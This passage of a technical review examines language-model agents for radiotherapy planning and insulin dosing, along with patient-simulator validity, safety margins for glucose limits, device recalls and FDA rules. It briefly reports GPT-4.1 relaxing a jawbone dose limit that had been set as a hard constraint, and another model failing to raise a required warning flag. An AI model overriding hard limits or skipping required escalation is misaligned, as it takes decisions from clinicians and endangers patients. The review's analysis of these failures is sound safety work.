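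For the second patient's refinement run, the instructions told the language model to write a warning flag if the maximum dose still failed after four attempts. The maximum dose failed ten times, but the model never wrote the flag. It could see only its last three attempts and was not told the attempt number. At attempt 7, it counted the three it could see and decided it was too early for the flag, so the surrounding software should count the attempts instead.

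The records can also help in choosing a limit on dose calculations per run. Of the 35 successful runs, 28 needed one calculation, five needed two, one needed three and one needed four. If the software had called a person after four failed calculations, it would have kept every success and avoided 22 of the 38 calculations in the failed runs. But four was chosen to fit this small set of runs, so another hospital would have to find its own limit. Xiao and colleagues stop after three rounds without improvement or ten rounds in total. When they removed the retrieved guidelines, five of the 23 cases reached the ten-round limit, although the final plans weren't measurably worse.

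Even with a limit on attempts, the software needs to check that each attempt worked. In one SAGE run, the language model shortened its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis, and only the first objective reached Eclipse. The optimiser couldn't run, so the software reported the previous plan's values for two attempts in a row. A glucose loop could fail in the same way and approve a new insulin plan based on an old plan's score. To prevent this, the software should give each plan an identifier and reject any score that doesn't carry it.

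Escalating every missed goal would be excessive, because even the expert reference plans in *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) met only 73.7% of the individual clinical criteria. Goals therefore need to be ranked before planning starts. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, GPT-4.1 tightened the jawbone goal to 58 Gy, but the dose levelled off near the 70 Gy limit, so the model relaxed the goal to protect the tumour dose. Relaxing a goal is ordinary practice when clinicians treat it as flexible, but Yang and colleagues had listed the jawbone limit among the hard constraints. The language model should ask before relaxing a goal if doing so would break a hard limit.

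### The full agent against simpler designs

OpenGray gives little reason to let a language model perform every step. The single review scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the full agent with Terra and used one call to the language model instead of up to 15. The difference is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.1 to 7.1 points, excludes zero, but a second test that Nusrat and Thind added later gave a p-value of 0.105, and 21 of the 30 patients showed no difference.

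The full agent's plans were at best slightly better than the controller's. It met every hard goal in 47 of 60 routine attempts (78%), against 70% for the controller with or without a review, and it usually gave the organs less radiation. The average brainstem dose, measured as D0.1cc, was 40.0 Gy instead of 43.9 Gy. But its beam patterns were almost three times as uneven by the dataset's measure of complexity, and a machine may have trouble delivering such patterns. None of the 540 submitted plans met the complexity limit used for the dataset's reference plans, and the full agent's were the furthest from it. Some of its advantage could disappear once the optimiser is limited to patterns a machine can deliver.

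RadOncGym gives stronger evidence for the language model. Miao and colleagues used 60 patients from the same family of datasets, each with ten different target dose distributions. The planner adjusts 12 weights over 16 rounds. A learned model quickly estimates the quality of each proposal, and the planner can run the full optimiser only three times. The table shows how much each method reduced plans' average violation of the clinical criteria, compared with leaving all weights at 1.

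| Method | Rounds | Full optimisations | Reduction (Gy) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard numerical search | 16 | 3 | 0.228 | 20 |
| Numerical search, more rounds | 64 | 3 | 0.484 | 38 |
| Best numerical search, more optimisations | 16 | 16 | 0.649 | 123 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 3 | 0.613 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, overall score only | 16 | 3 | 0.590 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, more optimisations | 16 | 16 | 0.690 | 136 |

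With the same budget, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than numerical search. The lead shrinks when the search gets more of the quick estimates, and nearly disappears when both methods can run the full optimiser 16 times. The language model mainly saves computing time, presumably because it already has information about what a spinal cord is and which weight protects it, while the search starts with 12 unlabelled numbers.

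In the version shown in the second GPT-5.6 Sol row, the language model received only an overall score, without a breakdown by criterion, and could not choose when to run the full optimiser. It did almost as well. Detailed feedback seems to add little when each proposal changes a few weights and the score is accurate.

Miao and colleagues didn't test a scripted controller like OpenGray's, which is also given the organ each weight belongs to. On OpenGray's ten development patients, that controller and the full agent with Terra scored almost the same for overall plan quality, at 0.879 and 0.878 out of 1. Until someone runs both on the same task with the same limits on the machine, the stronger case is for the simpler design, in which code checks the request for known conflicts, a language model reads the notes, and a script does the planning.

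## How well patient simulators predict real patients

Glucose is harder to predict than a radiation dose because it depends on digestion, insulin absorption and hormones, which vary between people and from day to day. A simulator check on an insulin plan is only as reliable as the simulator's glucose predictions. Much of the published evidence on how closely simulated glucose matches real glucose concerns the UVA/Padova simulator.

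### What the 2008 acceptance covers

The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests in January 2008, according to Kovatchev (2009), one of its developers. Slides by Cobelli (2022), another developer, still show clinical trials after the simulation stage.

For that purpose, the simulator mainly has to expose bad algorithms before they are tested on volunteers. *Diabetes Technology* notes that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in patients, but that simulation is useful for testing extreme situations and ruling out inefficient approaches. Later papers sometimes infer more from the decision. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, for example, credits the simulator with "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability".

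A test on 300 virtual patients can show that an algorithm often causes low glucose, even if none of them closely resembles a real person. A plan check predicts only one person's next day, so errors won't cancel out as they can across a population.

### Where the virtual patients came from

Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) write in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that when the simulator was first released, reliable parameter distributions existed only for adults without diabetes. These came from 204 healthy people, according to Visentin's doctoral thesis. The developers kept the variation between these people but shifted some of the averages, for example by raising the liver's baseline glucose output. They then made the virtual children more sensitive to insulin than the adults, and the adolescents less sensitive.

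The differences between age groups in the 2008 version therefore come from adjusted adult figures, not from measurements in children. Luo and Zhu used Simglucose, which reproduces that version, so their finding that language models did worse in simulated children and adolescents depends partly on these adjustments.

Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in recent clinical trials of automated insulin delivery than in the virtual patients of the simulator's 2008 version. For a safety check, underestimating hypoglycaemia is worse than overestimating it, because a plan that would cause hypoglycaemia in a real patient can pass.

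Dalla Man and colleagues describe how the 2013 version addressed the problem. Insulin's effect now grows as glucose falls below a person's baseline and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. The developers lowered the average baseline from 140 to 120 mg/dL and added glucagon. They also discarded implausible virtual patients, including those with the most unusual combinations of parameters. Discarding them makes the virtual population more realistic on average, but a real patient can still have an unusual combination.

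Dalla Man and colleagues tested the new insulin equation on data from 32 people with type 1 diabetes whose glucose had been lowered steadily to 50 mg/dL. They fitted a simple model to the readings down to 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the readings below 60. The predictions were too low, as they had expected, because the simple model left out the hormones that bring glucose back up. But the test doesn't show that these hormones explain the whole error. The equations for injected glucagon are based on even less data, only 13 data sets from 11 adults, and the researchers acknowledge that it was hard to separate glucagon's effect from insulin's.

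Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues aimed to reproduce the distribution of glucose seen in trials, and concluded that the revised simulator matches the glucose traces of a clinical trial. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* therefore seems too harsh in describing the simulator as "validated only in silico". But a simulator can reproduce the distribution while predicting the wrong glucose curve for each person.

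The next improvement was to vary insulin sensitivity by time of day. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2015), in *Circadian Variability of Insulin Sensitivity*, derived seven daily patterns from 20 patients and built them into the simulator. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, report that the next version reproduces the variation within a day and the rise in glucose overnight. They describe this as extending the simulator's validity from single-meal to single-day scenarios.

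Banerjee and Gupta cite the 2014 description of the simulator. If they used that version, they checked 24-hour plans in a simulator that its developers later described as suited to single meals. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* simulated several meals in commercial version 3.2, which has no daily variation in insulin sensitivity, and acknowledges that this limits what those simulations can show.

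### Missing processes

Simulators leave out some processes entirely. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the UVA/Padova simulator doesn't model physical activity. A third of Banerjee and Gupta's disrupted days involved new actions such as interval training, but they don't list exercise among the simulator's inputs. A plan that passed for a day with exercise may therefore have been tested as if the patient had not exercised.

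*Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS for Long term usage* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes how a simulator's prediction can go wrong. Hard exercise straight after a meal makes the body much more sensitive to insulin, so the usual bolus can cause dangerous hypoglycaemia. Suppose a person whose glucose is 110 mg/dL takes 4 units of insulin for a 60 g lunch. Each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, so the dose offsets the meal's 200 mg/dL rise. If a run raises insulin sensitivity by 30%, the same dose lowers glucose by 260 mg/dL and the person ends up at 50 mg/dL, while a simulator that leaves out exercise predicts 110 mg/dL.

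Other researchers have built a simulator that includes an exercise model, using data from 20 people with type 1 diabetes to generate a virtual population. They checked it by building a virtual twin of each person and comparing the twin's time in the target glucose range with the person's. This simulator is a better starting point for plans that include aerobic exercise, but 20 people are too few to cover the range of responses, and interval training can raise glucose instead of lowering it.

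Illness and stress usually increase the need for insulin, and the menstrual cycle can change it too. Dalla Man and colleagues' equations cover the gut, liver, muscle, fat and glucagon, but not illness, stress or the menstrual cycle. A designer can imitate some of their effects by changing the simulated patient's insulin sensitivity, but someone then has to estimate how ill the patient is and how much that changes the sensitivity.

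### Wrong inputs

Even an accurate model of the body can make wrong predictions if the patient's actual day differs from the simulated one. Simulators are well suited to studying the effects of such differences. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes how the University of Cambridge's simulator can test a control algorithm against wrong carbohydrate estimates, unannounced meals, lost sensor data and large calibration errors.

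A single simulated run of a plan doesn't reveal an error in the input, because the planner and the simulator both use the same wrong value. If a user reports 75 g of carbohydrate but the meal contains 45 g, the planner calculates insulin for 75 g and the simulated patient digests 75 g, so the simulated glucose curve looks fine. With a carbohydrate ratio of 15 g per unit, the real patient gets 2 units too much insulin.

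Miscounting carbohydrates also affects the fitted model. Suppose someone always records 40 g for a meal that contains 50 g. Software that fits the meal response to these records will overestimate the glucose rise per gram by 25%. At most meals the two errors cancel. But when the person eats something with a printed label and enters the true amount, the simulator will overestimate the rise, and too large an insulin dose may pass the check.

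Skipped steps are harder to anticipate. A plan might pass only because it includes a snack before a run, and the user might forget the snack. The extra simulations suggested earlier, with a smaller lunch or a missed bolus, should therefore also test leaving out each step that protects against low glucose. The software can then warn the user about any step the plan needs in order to pass.

### Personal parameters and the pregnancy data

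A simulator's parameters can also be wrong for an individual patient. Banerjee and Gupta fitted their three insulin coefficients to data from two groups of people using Tandem's Control-IQ. One group had ten people with two weeks of data each, and the other had 24 pregnant women in a 30-week study.

| | Not pregnant | Pregnant | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁, how fast insulin spreads | 0.098 | 0.072 | below 0.01 |
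| n, how fast it clears | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.04 |
| p₁, how strongly it builds up | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Replay error | 11.1 | 12.8 | 0.7 |

The paper gives no unit for the error, which is presumably in mg/dL. Two of the three coefficients differed clearly between the groups, so a model with one group's values would be wrong for the other. The similar replay errors (p = 0.7) are weak evidence for Banerjee and Gupta's view that the fitting worked equally well in both groups, because the groups were so small. The errors also varied more among the pregnant women (±3.4, compared with ±1.3), so the fit was probably much worse for some of them.

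The comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show how one woman's coefficients change over a pregnancy. It also leaves out insulin sensitivity, which the software doesn't fit. In later pregnancy, the main change is that the same amount of insulin lowers glucose less. Because the software can't adjust the strength of insulin's effect, it may adjust the timing instead.

The fitted values give some reason to suspect this. If k₁ is a rate per minute, like the other two coefficients, the paper's equations make insulin peak about 18 minutes after a dose in the first group and 22 minutes after a dose in the pregnant women. Rapid-acting insulin given under the skin usually takes 40 minutes or more to peak in the blood. A model can apparently reproduce past glucose readings fairly well if its other parts compensate for insulin that acts too fast.

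### Replaying the past and predicting a different dose

A replay runs the simulator with the meals and doses a person actually had and compares the result with the sensor readings. Planning treatment requires predicting what a different dose would do, and simulators that replay the past equally well can give different predictions.

Suppose two models represent the same person, who always takes 1 unit of insulin per 15 g of carbohydrate. In model A, 15 g of carbohydrate raises glucose by 50 mg/dL and 1 unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL. In model B, both changes are 30 mg/dL. After a meal with 45 g of carbohydrate and 3 units of insulin, both models return glucose to its starting value of 110 mg/dL, so the final readings don't show which model is right. If the planner proposes 4 units for that meal, model A predicts 60 mg/dL and model B predicts 80 mg/dL. If model A is right and the simulator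 uses model B, the check passes a dose that causes hypoglycaemia.

The records can distinguish the two models if they include a missed bolus or a correction dose taken without food. The shape of the glucose curve also helps, because food and insulin act at different speeds. An automated pump makes the models harder to tell apart because it cuts insulin whenever glucose is falling, so the treatment in the data depends on the patient's condition, as in the sepsis records.

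Some replay methods add a correction signal for whatever the equations can't account for, such as an unrecorded snack, so the replay fits the past closely even if the parameters are poor. The software keeps the same signal when it changes the dose. This is reasonable if the signal represents a snack, but less reasonable if it compensates for an incorrect insulin sensitivity.

Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference*, measured the gap between replay and prediction. They generated 22 hours of sensor readings for each of 50 simulated patients, using a simplified version of the UVA/Padova equations. They then used three methods to estimate eight parameters for each patient. One was ReplayBG, an open-source program that fits a model to sensor, meal and insulin records. Another searched for the single best set of parameters.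 The third, a neural network trained on 5,000 simulated patients, also estimated the patient's state at the start of the recording. The table shows the typical error in mg/dL.

| Method | Same day | Next day | Altered meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayBG | 8.3 | 20.8 | 17.8 |
| Single best fit | 17.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Neural network | 15.1 | 16.1 | 15.6 |

ReplayBG was the most accurate on the day it had fitted, but its error was two and a half times as large on the next day. The neural network fitted the first day less closely but predicted the next day better. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to ReplayBG's assumption that no food or insulin is still active at the start. When some is, the fitting process distorts the parameters to match the glucose curve. ReplayBG's estimates of baseline glucose were off by 19 mg/dL on average, compared with 5 mg/dL for the network.

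ReplayBG's uncertainty ranges were also far too narrow. Its 95% ranges contained the true parameter 23% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the network's. A designer who tests a plan on many versions of the patient drawn from such narrow ranges would get a false sense of safety.

These conditions were favourable because the test patients followed the equations being fitted, with no missing processes, and their parameters came from the distribution used to train the network. The tests also didn't isolate a change in the insulin dose. Errors in real patients could be larger. The replay errors of 11.1 and 12.8 in the pregnancy data therefore can't be treated as prediction errors.

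*Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (2024) reports the most direct test on real people. It used a crossover trial in which the same people tried two modes of automated insulin delivery: a hybrid mode, in which users announce meals, and a fully closed mode, in which the algorithm works alone. The researchers built a simulator from each person's data in one mode, ran the other mode in it, and compared the result with what happened in the trial. The test covered 64 combinations of person and mode.

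Average time in range was similar in simulation and in the trial: 84.9% and 84.3% in the hybrid mode, and 76.6% and 77.4% in the fully closed mode. The confidence intervals are compatible with a difference of about 4 percentage points. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a replay, because the simulator predicted the effect of a treatment that was not in the data used to build it. But these are averages, so they give little information about the error for one person.

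Time below range failed the equivalence test. The data couldn't show that the simulated and real figures were close enough, though this doesn't prove they differed. A related risk score that gives more weight to deeper lows passed, but Banerjee and Gupta's acceptance rule uses only time below range.

Time below 70 mg/dL is harder to predict than time in range (70–180 mg/dL), because it depends only on the low tail of the glucose distribution. Suppose a patient's glucose over a day is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL. Lowering the average from 140 to 130 mg/dL raises time in range from about 80% to 83%, and time below 70 from 4.0% to 6.7%. If the patient's true average were 130 and a simulator predicted 140, its estimate of time in range would be nearly right, but it would not show that the patient exceeds the 4% limit on time below 70.

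Comparisons of simulators' predictions with real patients' outcomes are still rare. Cappon and Facchinetti reviewed eight personal simulators for type 1 diabetes in 2025. According to *PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026), they identified the lack of real-world validation and the lack of comparisons between simulators as the most critical barriers to adoption.

### How large a safety margin has to be

With an estimate of the prediction error, a designer can calculate how far above 70 mg/dL the simulated glucose has to stay. Suppose that real glucose equals the simulated value plus an error, and that the error at the day's lowest point is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL. If the lowest simulated value is 75, then

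P(real glucose below 70) = Φ((70 − 75) / 12) = Φ(−0.42) ≈ 0.34

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The plan passes a limit of 70 and still has a 34% chance of breaking it. Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so for a risk of 5%

lowest acceptable simulated value = 70 + 1.645 × 12 ≈ 90 mg/dL

The table shows the same calculation using the three errors that Hoang and colleagues found: ReplayBG's on the same day, the network's on the next day, and ReplayBG's on the next day. The last column gives the risk of a more serious low (under 54 mg/dL) if the designer keeps the limit at 90.

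| Standard deviation (mg/dL) | Risk of under 70 at a simulated low of 75 | Simulated low needed for 5% risk | Risk of under 54 at a simulated low of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 27% | 84 | below 0.01% |
| 12 | 34% | 90 | 0.1% |
| 16.1 | 38% | 96 | 1.3% |
| 20.8 | 40% | 104 | 4.1% |

Using the replay error instead of the prediction error is most dangerous when estimating the risk of severe lows. A designer who assumed an error of 12 mg/dL when the true error was 20.8 would underestimate the risk of glucose under 54 by a factor of about 30. With the larger error, the plan would have to keep predicted glucose above 104 mg/dL all day, which many people could manage only by accepting more high glucose.

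The calculation makes several assumptions that, when wrong, tend to leave the limit too low to be safe. It assumes that the simulator is right on average at low glucose, which the 2008 version wasn't. If the simulator reads 5 mg/dL too high there, the limit has to rise by 5. It also assumes that the error at the lowest point is typical of the whole day, but glucose may be harder to predict after exercise or a large bolus, when lows are most likely.

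For a limit of 90 mg/dL to keep the risk at 5%, the plan must also have only one risky moment. If simulated glucose falls to 90 after breakfast, after dinner and overnight, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one real value under 70 is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Keeping that chance at 5% takes a margin of about 25 mg/dL, which means a limit of 95. Finally, the planner must not have revised the plan to suit the simulator, because revision tends to favour plans that look safe because of the simulator's errors.

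### Anaesthesia as a contrast

A planner can use a less accurate patient model if it can quickly measure the effect of each dose. In *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020) trained a controller that measures how deeply unconscious a patient is and adjusts the dose of the anesthetic propofol every five seconds. In their standard patient, the propofol concentration in the brain takes about four minutes to close half its gap with the concentration in the blood.

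The study tested the controller on 1,000 simulated patients, whose brain concentration needed for half the drug's maximum effect ranged from 2 to 6 units. The controller used the same generic drug model for everyone, yet it stayed within 5% of the target 94% of the time because the measurements showed when the model was wrong. The study included no real patients, so it supports the value of rapid feedback in principle but doesn't validate the drug model.

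A glucose sensor also gives frequent readings, but each bolus acts for hours, so a 24-hour plan with several boluses needs an accurate prediction.

### A proposed series of validation tests

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes a way to judge whether a digital twin, a simulator fitted to one individual, can predict that person's outcome under a treatment they didn't receive (a counterfactual). The framework separates the causal claims that data can test from those that data can't. It has five levels, and each builds on the ones before it. The glucose examples in the table are illustrations.

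| Level | What is compared with reality | Example for a glucose simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The overall distribution of outcomes | Glucose in virtual patients and in trial participants |
| 1 | The distribution within subgroups | The same comparison for children or pregnant women |
| 2 | Each person's own outcome | Predicted and measured glucose on a person's next day |
| 3 | The effect of a treatment in a randomised trial | The change when people switch control algorithms |
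| 4 | Behaviour under stress tests | Whether predicted glucose falls as the insulin dose rises |

On this scale, the 2014 comparison with trial data is mostly a Level 0 test. Banerjee and Gupta's replays used the same days for fitting and testing, so they don't count as predictions, though they resemble Level 2 tests. The 2024 crossover study reaches Level 3 for time in range but not for time below range. The dose test suggested earlier for the learned predictor in DIETS would be a Level 4 test.

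Levels 0 to 2 compare the simulator with outcomes under treatments that people received. To trust it for other treatments, Laudy must also assume transportability, meaning that the simulator's error doesn't grow by more than a stated amount when the treatment changes. This is more plausible for a change in dose, such as from 3 to 4 units of insulin, than for a change to a treatment that works differently, such as a first session of interval training.

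Laudy also derives a limit on the error in an average treatment effect:

error ≤ 2ε × (b − a)

Here ε is the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible outcomes. For time below range, which runs from 0 to 100%, an ε of 0.05 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. That is too large to enforce a limit of 4%, and any extra error from changing the treatment would add to it.

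Even a simulator that passes every test may be wrong about how many patients would benefit from switching treatments, because nobody can observe the same person under two treatments at the same moment. Laudy describes two simulators that predict the same average benefit and the same spread of outcomes under each treatment, so no data can show which is right. In one, people who do well under the first treatment also tend to do well under the second, and 87% benefit from switching. In the other, people who do well under the first tend to do poorly under the second, and only 61% benefit.

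This matters less for a simulator check because the acceptance rule concerns only the outcome of the proposed plan. The check doesn't need to predict how the same day would have gone under another plan, though it would need to if the software presented the new plan to the user as better for them than the old one.

Laudy doesn't test a simulator against the framework and leaves extending the framework to continuous treatments for later work. Insulin requires that extension because a planner can choose any dose at any time, while a trial usually compares two or three treatments. Researchers could test more doses by randomly varying a person's boluses within limits that a clinician considers safe, for example by 5% in either direction over several weeks. If the simulator is right about that person's insulin sensitivity, it should predict the difference in glucose between the higher and lower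 doses as well as the average glucose.

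## Devices in use and regulatory requirements

A search of FDA records and news reports up to 3 November 2026 found no authorised device in which a language model plans insulin doses, and no trial in which patients followed such plans. The nearest product is UpDoc, a phone app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and in June 2026 its maker announced it as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models (UpDoc, 2026).

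### What the language model does in UpDoc

A clinician using UpDoc chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing or talking, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the dosing logic is a fixed algorithm and the language model handles the conversation. UpDoc therefore resembles the designs described earlier in which a language model interprets free text and other software chooses the doses. It is not for people with type 1 diabetes.

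The public record leaves some doubt about what the FDA reviewed. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a "Conversation Service" among the app's components but never mentions a language model. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, adds that the record names no prompt or model version. Innolitics leaves open whether the June announcement referred to a newer clearance. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way", which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim.

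The clearance is also weak evidence that the app improves treatment. The FDA found UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator, after software, cybersecurity and usability tests. According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, no clinical testing was done for the application.

Innolitics traces the product to a randomised trial at Stanford that ended in December 2022. The 32 participants, all adults with type 2 diabetes, adjusted their basal insulin with either a voice assistant or standard care. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days without it. The trial supports using a voice assistant to follow a clinician's protocol. It ended more than a year before the first public reports that UpDoc used large language models, so it doesn't show how reliably such a model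 would collect the data.

Innolitics argues that with fixed dosing logic, the main risk from the language model is that it extracts the wrong facts. Suppose a patient says their morning glucose is 70 mg/dL and the app records 170. The algorithm might raise the dose when it should lower it. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, so 20 units could become 24. But clinicians can allow increases as often as every three days, and three wrong 20% increases in a row would bring the dose to almost 35 units unless the clinician's maximum was lower. Showing the patient each recorded number would be a better safeguard against this error than the 20% limit alone.

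The UpDoc app also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover. A planning loop could use the same rule for illnesses that its simulator doesn't model. In type 1 diabetes, however, the lock should stop only the planner, because stopping the pump could cause ketoacidosis.

### Results from automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin pumps provide better evidence about software that changes doses without approval for each change. The main trial of Control-IQ followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months. Average time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the group that used a sensor and a pump without automation. The one case of ketoacidosis occurred in the automated group.

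The FDA describes a study of SmartAdjust, another control algorithm, in people with type 2 diabetes. Their glucose control was better than before the study, and there were no serious adverse events related to the technology. The improvement is harder to attribute to the algorithm than in the Control-IQ trial, because the study compared participants with their own earlier results, and people often manage their diabetes more carefully during a study.

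Ngabonziza and colleagues write that several analyses of marketed systems in everyday use, including their own, found that users spend a significant amount of time with high glucose after meals, and more time after larger meals. A planner might help by suggesting smaller meals or earlier boluses, but these results don't show whether people would follow that advice.

### Recalls and the return to manual control

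A device can cause harm even if its control algorithm works correctly. In 2023, Insulet recalled an Android version of its Omnipod 5 app because of an error in the bolus calculator. If a user changed a dose and typed the decimal point first, the app ignored it, so ".5" became 5 units. For someone whose sensitivity factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra 4.5 units could lower glucose by 225 mg/dL. Checking the plan in a simulator with a dose of 0.5 units would not have caught this error, because it happened later, when the user typed the dose into the app.

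In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its iPhone app for the t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery early. The FDA listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths. Because the fault was in a companion app, a maker that adds a planner to a phone has to test how it affects the pump's battery life and communication as well as doses.

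When automation stops, the user also needs to know how much insulin is still active. The system that Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta describe gives a small dose of insulin every five minutes. If these doses add up to 1.5 units over an hour and the user remembers only the boluses they took themselves, a manual correction could be up to 1.5 units too large. The device should show all active insulin at handover, including the automatic doses.

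The plan in use may also become unsafe if automation stops. A plan might pass the simulator check only because the simulated pump reduces basal insulin at 2 am. If the sensor fails at midnight and the real pump returns to a preset rate, that reduction never happens. The software should therefore also simulate each plan with automation stopping at several times of day. If the plan fails in those runs, the user needs an alternative before going to sleep.

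### Monitoring during delivery

Even a thorough check beforehand will miss some situations. Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that an unlikely, untested situation becomes a practical concern when people use a device for years. A situation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any day has about a 31% chance of affecting a user within ten years.

A monitor can catch some of these cases by checking the pump's commands during delivery. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes one that sits between the controller and the pump. It has access only to the sensor readings and the commands, and it replaces a command that looks dangerous in the current situation. For example, increasing insulin might be safe when glucose is rising but dangerous when glucose is falling and plenty of insulin is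 still active.

The monitor's rules are in signal temporal logic. A rule of this kind might be

always: if glucose < a and glucose is falling and insulin on board > b, do not increase insulin

Experts decide which variables belong in the rule, and software learns thresholds such as a and b for each patient. To learn the thresholds, Zhou and colleagues inserted faults into a simulated controller and collected the runs that ended in dangerous glucose levels. The learning method puts each threshold as close as possible to these examples while still covering them all. If increases in insulin led to hypoglycaemia with 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0 units on board, b would be just under 2.1. The monitor would then miss a dangerous case at 1.8 units, so it depends on how well the simulated faults cover the real ones.

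The researchers tested the monitor with two controllers, two simulators and 20 patient profiles. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards detected. The monitor's average F1 score was up to 1.4 times that of other monitors, including ones based on medical guidelines, model predictive control and machine learning. It prevented the hazard in 54% of cases. A monitor can block the next dose, but the insulin that will cause low blood sugar may already be in the body by the time the monitor detects a problem. The experiments also assumed correct sensor readings, so they did not test how the monitor performs with a faulty sensor.

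*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes software that detects when a user isn't operating a device as its designers intended. Its example is a meal that the user doesn't announce. The software calculates how glucose and insulin relate over time and turns the result into a greyscale image. A classifier trained for that person then classifies the image as showing an unannounced meal or not.

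The data came from a study of automated insulin delivery in which participants ate snacks without a bolus. Only five participants had enough usable snacks, 55 in total. For each snack, the "meal" example runs from 30 minutes before it to two hours after, and the "no meal" example covers the next two and a half hours. Ngabonziza and colleagues made 1,555 images of each kind from these periods.

There are about 28 images per snack, so many of them must be closely related. A fair test of the classifier has to keep all the images from one snack in either the training set or the test set, or it could recognise snacks from its training data. The test should also include ordinary periods at the same time of day, because the "no meal" examples always come later than the "meal" ones. Even an accurate detector might be too slow if it needs the full two hours after a meal, because a full meal bolus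 could be dangerously late by then. The safer response to an alarm is to ask the user what they ate and run the simulator again.

### US requirements for the loop

The requirements depend on what the software does with its plan. If it commands a pump to deliver insulin automatically, the US rules for interoperable automated glycaemic controllers would probably apply. These rules require clinical data that represent the intended users and how they will use the device, so tests on simulated patients alone are unlikely to be enough. The maker must also show in a usability study that users can operate the device safely, and that treatment remains safe when the connection to a pump or sensor fails and when it returns.

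The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models applies to the simulator. Under it, the maker states what question the model will be used to answer and in what circumstances, then assesses the risk of relying on the model. That risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In a planning loop, both are high if passing the simulation is the only condition for carrying out a plan. The maker would then need strong evidence that the simulator predicts how changed doses affect individual patients, especially at low glucose. The guidance covers models based on physical or biological equations and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, such as the learned patient model in SepsisAgent.

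Another FDA guidance from 2023 covers physiologic closed-loop devices, which adjust treatment automatically based on patient measurements. It deals with differences between patients, sensor faults and the switch to a fallback mode. It also warns that people may trust automation too much or lose the skills they need when it stops. The maker of the planning loop should test whether a user who has relied on the planner for months can still calculate a bolus.

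None of these texts deals specifically with language models. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the subject, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years. The main guidance documents on AI in devices came several years after a similar discussion paper in 2019.

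The discussion paper ranks software by how independently it acts and by the harm a wrong output could cause. A planner that tells a patient how much insulin to take would rank high for harm. Its rank for independence would depend on whether it advises the patient or controls the pump. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a related concern about conversations that begin with general information and become more directive. A user might ask why their glucose rises after pasta and, a few messages later, be told what dose to take.

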